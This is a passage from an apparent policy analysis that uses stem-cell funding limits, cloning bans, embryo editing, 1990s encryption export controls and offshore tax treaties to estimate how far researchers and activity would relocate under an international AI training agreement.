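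The limit still mattered, because the federal government funds most academic biomedical research in the United States. Bush had said that more than sixty lines would qualify, but only 21 were available five years later, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine 2006). All of them had been in contact with mouse cells, which made them hard to use in medicine. Anyone who wanted to study newer lines needed private money and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because of the time and resources this took. Studies of migration would not count him, because he cut back his work but did not move.

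### The famous departures

Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in England in 2001. His move became the standard example of an American brain drain because the news came at about the same time as Bush's announcement of his stem-cell policy, although Levine notes that Pedersen had decided to leave before the policy existed. Pedersen blamed political uncertainty, so his case suggests that the prospect of restrictions can drive people out before any rule takes effect. AI researchers might similarly start leaving while governments are still negotiating an agreement.

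Singapore recruited more systematically, opening a large research campus called Biopolis in 2003 and offering foreign scientists generous long-term funding. Alan Colman, a British member of the group that cloned Dolly the sheep, had moved to Singapore in 2002 to work for a stem-cell company. The cancer geneticists Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins followed from the US National Cancer Institute in 2006, but returned to America about five years later.

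These moves are weak evidence that restrictions drive scientists away. Colman came from Britain, which allowed the research, and Copeland and Jenkins were best known for studying cancer in mice. BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* observed at the time that supporters of the research used the fear of losing scientists to argue for looser rules, and that Australians worried about losing theirs to the United States. Singapore's money and facilities would probably have attracted some people whatever the rules elsewhere.

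### Job offers, intentions and moves

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tried to replace such anecdotes with data. In autumn 2005 he invited 1,033 American stem-cell scientists to take a survey, and 365 gave usable answers. For comparison, he surveyed biomedical scientists in less controversial fields a few months later and received 1,029 usable answers, a response rate of 27%.

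Stem-cell scientists who ran laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), which quotes Levine's article in *Nature Biotechnology*. About 12% had received offers from both abroad and within the United States. However, an offer shows only that somebody wants to hire a scientist, and universities were competing for stem-cell researchers partly because the field was new and exciting.

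When Levine asked laboratory heads about their plans, about 34% of those in stem-cell research thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of those in other fields. These figures do not measure emigration, because scientists can change institutions without leaving the country. Among junior stem-cell scientists, 21% said that if they moved, they would prefer another country, compared with 7% of junior scientists in other fields. Levine attributes this gap mainly to the larger number of foreigners among the junior stem-cell scientists, some of whom presumably wanted to go home.

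State law seemed to affect whether stem-cell scientists expected to leave. After Levine allowed for age, tenure and other factors, those working in states with restrictive rules rated their likelihood of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. But only 15% of laboratory heads named state research funding as the most important of eight possible reasons to choose a new post, while 37% named good collaborators. All these figures may be too high, because people unhappy with the policy had more reason to answer the survey.

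The addresses on published papers are better evidence of where researchers went than the job offers and stated intentions, which might suggest an exodus. Among human embryonic stem-cell researchers in the United States who changed cities, the proportion who went abroad rose briefly in 2003 and then fell back. The rise was too small to distinguish reliably from the ordinary movements of other life scientists. The addresses show no sign of an exodus, though they miss people who left and stopped publishing.

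### What happened to the research

Furman and colleagues measured research output instead of migration. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited them each year. They used these citations as a proxy for new research because almost anyone working in the field would cite at least one of the papers.

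A simple comparison of citations before and after 2001 would mislead, because science was also growing faster abroad than in the United States. Furman and colleagues therefore made the same counts for about fifty papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists also discovered around 1998 and that the policy did not affect. They decided against using other stem-cell research as the main comparison, because scientists discouraged from using human embryos might have switched to it. In simplified form, their estimate is

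*(G<sub>US</sub> / G<sub>abroad</sub>) for embryonic stem cells ÷ (G<sub>US</sub> / G<sub>abroad</sub>) for RNA interference*

where *G* is the number of citations after the policy divided by the number before it. A result of 1 would mean that the policy had no effect. The actual result was about 0.60 to 0.65, so American output was 35–40% below what they would have expected.

Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered from 2004 onward. Scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could raise money elsewhere. The shortfall was also smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues than for papers by Americans alone. An American could keep working in the field by finding a partner in a permissive country, without moving there.

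Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers over the whole decade and found no significant effect on total American output. Output could still have fallen temporarily, especially as scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the field's first five years. The international comparison is more relevant to an AI agreement, because some restrictive countries banned research that the United States only declined to fund.

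| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Israel | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| All restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| All permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The restrictive countries' share of papers on human embryonic stem cells was less than half their share in the other two fields. Israel and Singapore had four times their usual share. A few permissive countries therefore gained a great deal from restrictions elsewhere without needing many immigrants, because their own scientists could enter the field and foreign scientists could collaborate with them from home. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance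 as an opportunity.

Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. The do-not-assist rule in MIRI's draft treaty would forbid this kind of collaboration on banned AI research. Germany's stem-cell law of 2002 had a similar effect, because it left German scientists unsure whether they could be prosecuted for helping foreign colleagues with work that was illegal in Germany. In 2008, after researchers complained that the law was isolating them, parliament limited it to work inside the country. A coalition should expect the same complaint from its own scientists.

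### How California kept people at home

In November 2004, Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years. At $300 million a year, this was more than twelve times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Connecticut, New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland also provided money, and universities such as Harvard raised it from private donors. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, argued that the federal limit had increased total funding by provoking states, companies and charities to fund the research themselves.

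Lawsuits delayed California's funding, and the state did not award its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. The promise of funding affected scientists sooner. In the 2005 survey, nearly 34% of the job offers that stem-cell scientists reported came from California, compared with 11% of offers in other fields. For *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, Levine (2007) asked scientists to name the three states where they would most like to work. Permissive states made up 66% of the answers from those who used or expected to use human embryonic stem cells, compared with 32% from scientists in other fields.

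Some of them acted on these preferences. Among researchers on human embryonic stem cells who changed cities, the share who moved to California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back to about 7%, the normal share for life scientists. Those already in California also became less likely to leave. Moves abroad fell as moves to California rose, so the state probably attracted some people who would otherwise have emigrated. However, the numbers are small, and most researchers in the field already worked in supportive states.

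California could pay for this research only because Congress had not banned it. A ceiling on AI training would rule out the same solution, but a joint project could play California's role by offering researchers lawful work in their own field. The project would need to hire widely. Furman and colleagues found that American scientists outside the leading universities did not recover as well, and the people a joint project turned down might be the most likely to leave.

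### Cloning and the failed treaty

Human reproductive cloning means making a child with the same genes as an existing person. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of one of that person's cells, and transfers the resulting embryo to a woman's womb. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep in this way, many countries banned using the technique to make children. Britain passed a law in 2001 within weeks of a court ruling that exposed a gap in its rules, and France later made reproductive cloning punishable by up to 30 years in prison. The United States never passed a federal ban, although some states did and the Food and Drug Administration said nobody could attempt it without its permission.

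In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty to ban cloning to produce children. Almost every government opposed such cloning, so a treaty looked achievable. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain, Singapore and China allowed. In November 2003 a committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later governments gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

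The negotiators agreed on which outcome they wanted to prevent, but they failed because they could not agree on how much related research to ban. An AI agreement has a similar problem, since governments that oppose superintelligence may disagree about which training methods and smaller models to prohibit.

### Why no cloned child appeared

Several people said they would clone a child despite the restrictions, and they considered the law when choosing where to work. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, spoke of working on a ship in international waters. In April 2002, on a visit to the United Arab Emirates, he said a woman in his programme was eight weeks pregnant with a clone. He never produced evidence of a birth.

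Clonaid was a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life. After FDA inspectors visited its American laboratory in 2001, it said it would do its cloning abroad. On 27 December 2002 its director, Brigitte Boisselier, announced in Florida that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before in another country. Clonaid promised genetic tests but never allowed them, and the journalist it had asked to arrange them said the claim might be a hoax.

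Technical difficulty is probably enough to explain why nobody had cloned a human at that time. The Dolly team had started with 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb, and nobody had yet cloned a monkey from a body cell. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had used more than 2,000 human eggs and faked the results. In 2013, scientists in Oregon became the first to do what he had claimed.

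In 2018 a Chinese team reported the birth of two healthy cloned monkeys after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. These clones came from the cells of a fetus. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, as copying a living adult would require, 42 surrogates gave birth to only two infants, and both soon died. A similar attempt with humans would need many donated eggs and many women willing to risk miscarriage or the death of a newborn, so it would be expensive and very hard to keep secret.

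Bans can't explain much of the early failure to clone a child, because anyone determined to try could still find countries without one. Clonaid's move abroad showed the limits of a national rule. Bans probably did more to keep respectable clinics, drug companies and universities away from such attempts. Without their help, a cloner would have had trouble finding skilled embryologists.

The threat of professional disgrace also deterred scientists, even where cloning was legal. An embryologist who joined Antinori risked losing future jobs, grants and the chance to publish, for a procedure that few patients wanted because infertile couples usually had other ways to have a child. The threat of disgrace has probably become more important since 2018, because the monkey experiments made human cloning look more feasible. But nobody can measure its effect separately from those of law and weak demand,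 and a secret attempt that failed would leave no public record.

### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had done the work in China, where official guidelines already prohibited it, and had used forged ethics documents. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited human embryos.

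Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, but others were interested in doing the same. Within days of his announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai reportedly wrote to ask whether he could teach its staff to edit embryos. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he also planned to make edited babies, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

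An American doctor had already moved the one illegal step of a treatment abroad. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, treated a woman whose mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy, which have their own DNA) carried a fatal disease. His team put the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg, fertilised it in New York, and sent the embryo to Mexico for transfer to her womb. She had a boy in April 2016. In 2017, more than a year after the birth, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

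Companies now want to edit embryos commercially. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised $30 million in 2025, the largest known investment in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Business Standard (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Preventive was exploring places that permit such research, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it won't begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe.

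No move had become public by autumn 2026. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) still described Preventive as a San Francisco company. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Cathy Tie's embryo-editing company, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March. She then founded Origin Genomics, whose New York laboratory NPR visited. Origin edits cells in the laboratory and hopes its data will persuade Congress to let the FDA consider experiments that could lead to a birth.

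Both companies can do years of research in the United States before they reach the step that American law forbids. They have little reason to leave until then, so their presence now does not show that they will stay. Alta Charo, a law professor who advises governments and companies, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which patients would travel to clinics in countries with looser rules. An AI company could likewise test methods on small models at home and do only the illegal training run abroad. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent this by restricting some of the research as well as the run.

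### How far the comparison with AI holds

Biologists can move more easily than a frontier AI company because they need only a modest laboratory and frozen embryos are easy to transport. When NPR visited Origin, Tie lifted a rod out of a tank of liquid nitrogen, and its four tubes could hold up to 40 embryos in total. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, by contrast, needs more than a megawatt of power. But an AI laboratory that only wants to exceed the draft treaty's training limit would not cost much more than a biology laboratory. Preventive's $30 million would almost have paid for those 1,000 chips at 2025 prices.

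AI researchers have much more to gain from moving than stem-cell and cloning researchers did. Companies employed fewer than 3% of the researchers who worked on human embryonic stem cells in the 2000s, and useful treatments were many years away. A frontier model can earn money within months, and a government might want it for military use, whereas no country expected a military advantage from human cloning. Host countries would therefore probably compete harder for AI researchers than they did for biologists, and AI researchers could probably demand more in return.

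Stigma would also restrain AI researchers less, at least at first. Most biologists already regarded cloning a child as wrong when governments began to ban it, and colleagues could enforce that view by refusing to work with anyone who tried. AI researchers have no such consensus, and training the largest models still brings prestige. A treaty might change this over time, especially after a serious accident. But investors put money into embryo editing within a decade of He Jiankui's disgrace, which suggests that professional disapproval can weaken quickly once people see a way to profit.

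A single violation could also have much worse consequences under an AI agreement. Zhang's patient had one child in defiance of American rules, and the rules kept working for almost everyone else, but an AI agreement might not survive the creation of one superintelligence.

Studies like these also could not detect the departure of so few people, even if it were enough to matter. The low end of the earlier estimate is fifty people, about 1% of the leading companies' technical staff. The stem-cell evidence suggests that a mass departure is unlikely if researchers have good lawful work at home, but a loss of 1% would have been indistinguishable from the ordinary moves of scientists between countries.

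## What cryptography export controls did to where software was written

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American companies mostly stayed in the country and paid foreigners to write the software abroad. This case resembles AI more closely than embryo research does, because the product was code and companies had a lot of money at stake.

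### Strong at home, weak abroad

A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Breaking an *n*-bit key therefore takes 2^(n − 40) times as much work as breaking a 40-bit key. This factor is about 65,000 for 56 bits and about 3 × 10^26 for 128 bits.

Until late 1996 the State Department treated nearly all encryption as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) reports that exporters needed a licence for each product and customer. Getting one could take weeks or months, and companies that sold through dealers often did not know who the final customer was. The rule applied even when the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. In 1992 RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, negotiated a faster procedure for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal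 computer of the time could break such a key in about a month.

No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had wanted legal limits on research and publication, but a study committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers. So companies could sell a strong version in America and a weak one abroad, as Netscape and Microsoft did with their web browsers. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and the two versions had to work together. Selling a weaker version abroad also made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product. Diffie and Landau argue that, as a result, many products had weak security both at home and abroad.

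In November 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. *Executive Order 13026* let the department consider whether foreigners sold comparable products, but did not require it to approve an export for that reason. In 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys.

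### Writing the code abroad

The rules covered help as well as goods. A BIS provision still in force in 2003 required US persons to get permission before giving foreigners technical assistance or training intended to help them develop controlled encryption abroad. This is the closest historical match to a do-not-assist rule, and it preceded a similar 2022 rule on Americans in China's chip industry. But it was narrower than MIRI's draft because it depended on intent, and teaching or discussing cryptography did not alone prove that intent.

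Companies that wanted to sell strong encryption worldwide therefore had to keep their American staff away from the code. C2Net, a Californian company with eleven employees, sold a secure web server called Stronghold. In Dennis's *Interview with Sameer Parekh*, the company's founder said that all development took place overseas, while the American office handled sales, marketing and documentation. He had two programmers abroad and would not say where, because he feared that the US government would press those countries to copy its controls. He thought larger companies had more to fear, because officials could make trouble for their other business, while C2Net sold only cryptography.

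RSA did much the same with the government's approval. In January 1999 it opened a subsidiary in Brisbane after months of talks with the Commerce Department, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*. It hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written a free program for securing web connections. It could then sell products with keys of any length, provided they contained no American technology and no American employees worked on them. RSA's president told Tech Monitor that moving production offshore was the only way to compete with foreign rivals.

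Australia also had export controls. *Australian Crypto?* (McLellan, 1999) quotes a newspaper report in which an Australian company said the country's signals-intelligence agency had told it that it would not get a permit to export its 448-bit product. RSA's arrangement therefore depended on the Australian government as well as the US government.

Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, had less success. In May 1997 it announced that it would sell foreign customers encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme. Sun owned 10% of Elvis+, and the software used a method that Sun had published two years earlier, as Steptoe's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed* notes. Technical help from Sun would have brought the software under American export controls, and Sun said it had given none. The Commerce Department opened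 an inquiry, and the NSA asked for the source code, according to Gage's *NSA Requests Source Code From Elvis+* (1997).

The inquiry was still open nine months later. A Sun executive said lawyers had advised the company that it needed no permission, but Sun waited anyway, partly because the US government was a major customer (Wall Street Journal article, reposted by EKR, 1998, in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export*). Meanwhile, the manager who had led the project resigned to start a security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+ and much of its development team. The government had held back a large company without finding that it had done anything wrong, but the people most committed to the project continued elsewhere.

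That manager is the only person in these cases who left an American company to do the work abroad. The others who wrote the offshore code were mostly foreigners working outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that American companies that bought foreign expertise tended to leave it abroad. Studies of emigration would have missed nearly all of this activity.

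### The program that left as a book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, which encrypted email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. After PGP spread over the internet, the US government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996.

In 1997, European activists found a legal way to export version 5 of PGP. The export rules covered source code in electronic form but exempted printed books, so PGP's makers published the code in 12 volumes. The activists took the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them back into a computer, which took more than 70 people more than 1,000 hours, according to Financial Cryptography (2008). The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that someone put a copy on a Dutch server, apparently illegally, before they had finished. The scanning was therefore useful mainly to people who wanted a lawful copy.

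### What the surveys counted

Hoffman and colleagues found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The team updated a survey that Trusted Information Systems, a security company, ran from 1993 to 1997, and found 149 new products in only three weeks. A lobby group that opposed the controls, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the research.

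Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise long after the United States had relaxed its controls.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 | February 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 656 | 805 | 546 |
| Countries outside the US | 29 | 35 | 54 |
| American products | 963 | Not recounted | 319 |
| Foreign share | 41% | Unknown | 63% |

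These counts show that people in many countries could write and sell encryption software. They do not show how many customers used it, because every product counts equally, or whether the controls caused the foreign production. If the controls had been the main cause, the foreign share should have fallen after 2000, but it was higher in 2016. That trend is uncertain, because the surveys used different methods and very few of the 1999 products reappeared in 2016. Foreign expertise also did not depend on American companies moving work abroad. When the US government invited proposals for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the fifteen candidates came from outside the United States.

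The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, is better evidence that the controls moved business. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European market, according to an advisory report to the Commerce Department that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of other software too. Finnish, Estonian and British companies advertised that their products were free of American restrictions.

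### Why the United States gave way

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would relax the controls. The new rules followed on 14 January 2000, and key length stopped being a major factor. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports afterwards, and could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. People who published free source code on the web only had to notify the government.

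Foreign competition alone does not explain when the controls changed. The head of Trusted Information Systems had presented its counts of foreign products to Congress in 1993 and 1994, and the controls remained for years. George Washington University, where Hoffman worked, says only that his 1999 survey "arguably" led to changes. Competition probably mattered more as an argument for lobbyists. When Sun announced its Russian deal, the trade association CCIA declared the policy unworkable in *Sun's Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence that U.S. Encryption* (1997), although Sun had not yet sold anything under the deal. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about a single laboratory abroad before it had trained a model.

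The lobbying found support in Congress, where by 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had passed all five House committees responsible for it. Diffie and Landau think that the administration changed the rules itself to avoid losing control of them through a new law, and that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. They worked for Sun, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the sequence of events fits their account.

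The courts added pressure but did not settle whether the constitutional right to free speech protected publishing encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that it protected his publishing the code of a new encryption method online. He won in a district court and then, in 1999, before a three-judge appeals panel. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed its rules before the hearing. The case may explain why the new rules treated published source code so leniently. Commercial pressure better explains the other changes, since most of the relaxation concerned products that companies sold.

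Diffie and Landau also credit the growth of the internet, free software written by people in many countries, and a military that wanted to buy secure commercial products. Since all these pressures coincided in the late 1990s, nobody can say how much each contributed.

The United States also failed to get other countries to maintain strict controls. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to lift controls on mass-market encryption only for keys of up to 64 bits, but each member still made its own licensing decisions. Then a report to the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners. Parties to an AI agreement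 might also loosen their rules if they came to believe the limits mainly served the United States or China.

### What the controls delayed

The controls helped keep encryption from most users for a long time. Diffie and Landau oppose them but say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, and that encryption still protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications at the end of the twentieth century. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. Encryption also spread slowly because it was hard to build into other systems and many customers did not ask for it.

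The delay could happen despite the hundreds of foreign products because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or operating system, and American companies dominated those markets. By controlling a few large suppliers, the government could affect millions of users who never thought about encryption. It had much less effect on a bank that sought out a German product, or on anyone willing to download PGP.

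The encryption controls worked worst against determined groups. An AI agreement would need to succeed against them, since one such group might be enough to defeat it.

### Where AI is easier to control, and where it is not

C2Net needed two programmers abroad, ordinary computers and published mathematics. A frontier laboratory would need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. A coalition could withhold the chips, whereas the American government could never stop foreign cryptographers from getting what they needed. Large training runs would therefore be harder to move than the encryption precedent suggests.

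The cryptography precedent is a much better guide to what would happen to training methods. A description of a more efficient method might fill a few dozen pages, which anyone could print or memorise. In the United States, a ban on publishing it would also raise the free-speech question that Bernstein's case left open.

Model weights are too large to export as a printed book. Apertus, the Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters, or about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Printed as two characters per byte, with 3,000 characters on a page, they would fill about 93 million pages. At the PGP volunteers' pace of six pages an hour, scanning them would take more than 15 million hours. But a pocket-sized drive can hold the same file, and an illegal copy could spread as PGP did.

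## What offshore finance shows about partial agreements

Wealthy people and companies have long used foreign countries to escape taxes and financial rules at home. Governments have responded with agreements that covered only some of those countries. Because banks and tax offices keep records, researchers can measure leakage far better in offshore finance than in embryo research or encryption.

### Moving an address and moving an activity

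A company can change its legal address without moving anything else. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that more than 18,000 companies had their registered address in a single Cayman Islands building whose only occupant was a law firm. The companies' staff, machines and customers were elsewhere.

Tax havens mostly attract registered addresses, because the tax on a profit depends on where a company books it. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, describes three ways a multinational group can book its profits in a haven. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell to a sister company in the haven at low prices and buy from it at high ones. It can borrow from the sister company and pay it interest. Or the group can transfer a patent, trademark or algorithm to the haven, without moving the engineers who wrote the algorithm, and have its other companies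 pay royalties for using it.

To estimate how much profit moves in these ways, Gidron and colleagues compare foreign-owned firms in each haven with local ones. They assume that without profit shifting both would earn the same profit for each dollar of wages, so that

*shifted profit = W × (r<sub>foreign</sub> − r<sub>local</sub>)*

where *W* is the wages that foreign-owned firms pay in the haven and *r* is the ratio of profits to wages. In Ireland in 2023 foreign-owned firms made $6.67 of profit per dollar of wages. Local firms made about 50 cents when the method was first applied, to data for 2015. If that is still roughly right, a foreign-owned firm with a wage bill of $100 million would book $667 million in profit, of which the method counts $617 million as shifted.

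Together, the havens received $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34% of the profits that companies booked outside their headquarters country. Ireland received the most ($184 billion), followed by the Netherlands and Singapore.

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, who developed the method, found a similar share of 36% for 2015 in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2022). An unusually productive foreign factory would look like a tax scheme under this method, but differences in equipment, industry or research spending did not explain the gap between foreign and local firms. A separate count also supports the estimate, since havens received about $649 billion in unusually high royalties, fees and interest from related companies in 2015, close to the $616 billion of excess profit. Figures for earlier years are weaker because they rest on the assumption that other countries' companies followed the same trend as American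 ones.

*The State of Tax Justice 2025*, a report by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, estimates that governments lost $1.7 trillion in corporate tax over six years, or about $280 billion a year. A 25% tax on $1,038 billion would yield a similar amount, $260 billion.

American companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2018 but only 41% in 2023, after the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and added rules against profit shifting. The share for other countries' companies rose from 27% to 31%. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the lower rate from that of the new rules.

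### Treaties that left some havens out

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested that claim with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world. For 13 havens, they could see how much the residents of each country had on deposit in every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They then estimated

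*log(deposits<sub>ijq</sub>) = α + β × treaty<sub>ijq</sub> + γ<sub>ij</sub> + θ<sub>q</sub> + ε<sub>ijq</sub>*

where *i* is the saver's country, *j* the haven and *q* the quarter. The treaty variable is 1 once the two countries have a treaty and 0 before. The term *γ* absorbs whatever is permanently different about a pair of countries, such as distance, *θ* absorbs events that affected everyone, such as the crisis, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient *β* therefore compares pairs that signed a treaty with pairs that did not.

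The estimate was −0.116, which means that a treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as the available evidence suggests, they withdrew around 22% of theirs. The treaties did not affect deposits between banks, which are unrelated to personal tax evasion, so a general decline in business with the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the drop.

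Little of the money seems to have returned to its owners' countries, since total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven it had no treaty with, but had no such effect where a treaty existed. One of France's richest people was secretly recorded discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts with her wealth manager, who suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

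Under the G20's target, a haven needed only twelve treaties to get off the list of uncooperative countries. Almost a third of the treaties signed in 2009 were between two havens. A complete network would have needed about 11,000 treaties.

The treaties were also weak where they did apply, because a tax office had to name a person it already suspected in order to request information. The United States made 894 requests under all its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Many evaders may have left their money where it was because they did not expect anyone to ask about it.

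### Automatic reporting, and the country that stayed out

In 2017 and 2018 more than 100 countries began to exchange bank information automatically under the Common Reporting Standard. Banks now have to report the balances and income of all foreign customers every year and identify the people behind most shell companies. All the large havens joined, but the United States did not. Its own law makes foreign banks report on American customers or face a tax on their income from the United States, but the country sends much less information in return.

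*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) uses the same kind of deposit data, up to the third quarter of 2017. Deposits in havens fell by 11.9% relative to those in other countries after the havens passed laws to implement the standard. Deposits that residents of EU and OECD countries held in the United States rose by 10.9% relative to those in other non-havens. In the published version, Casi and colleagues put the fall in havens at about $45 billion and the rise in the United States at about $55 billion. The data do not show whether the money that left the havens went to the United States, and they end before many countries had exchanged any account information.

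Later studies with individual tax records are more encouraging. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched the roughly 650,000 reports that Denmark receives from foreign banks each year to the tax returns and bank transfers of the whole population. To detect money being brought home, they compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, which the new standard should not have affected. The two moved together until 2012. After governments announced the standard in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others, almost entirely because of the richest 1%.

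Boas and colleagues conclude that Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth they would otherwise have hidden and began to declare another 20%. A further 10% became visible to the tax office, which could tax it through audits. Together, these changes cut untaxed offshore wealth by about 70%. Banks are partly responsible for the remaining 30%. When Danes moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, the foreign bank had sent no report in close to 30% of cases.

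Denmark has a well-funded tax office and its people hold relatively little wealth offshore, so other countries may do worse. In Norway, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation*, found that people who became rich after the change were much less likely to move money to a haven. South Africans declared notably more foreign income but were still far from fully compliant, according to Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*

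The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion worldwide fell by a factor of about three in ten years. But *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) reports that offshore wealth has stayed at about 7% of household financial wealth since 2001, while its location has shifted from Switzerland towards Asia, Britain and the United States. Most of the fall in evasion therefore seems to come from people declaring wealth that they still keep offshore.

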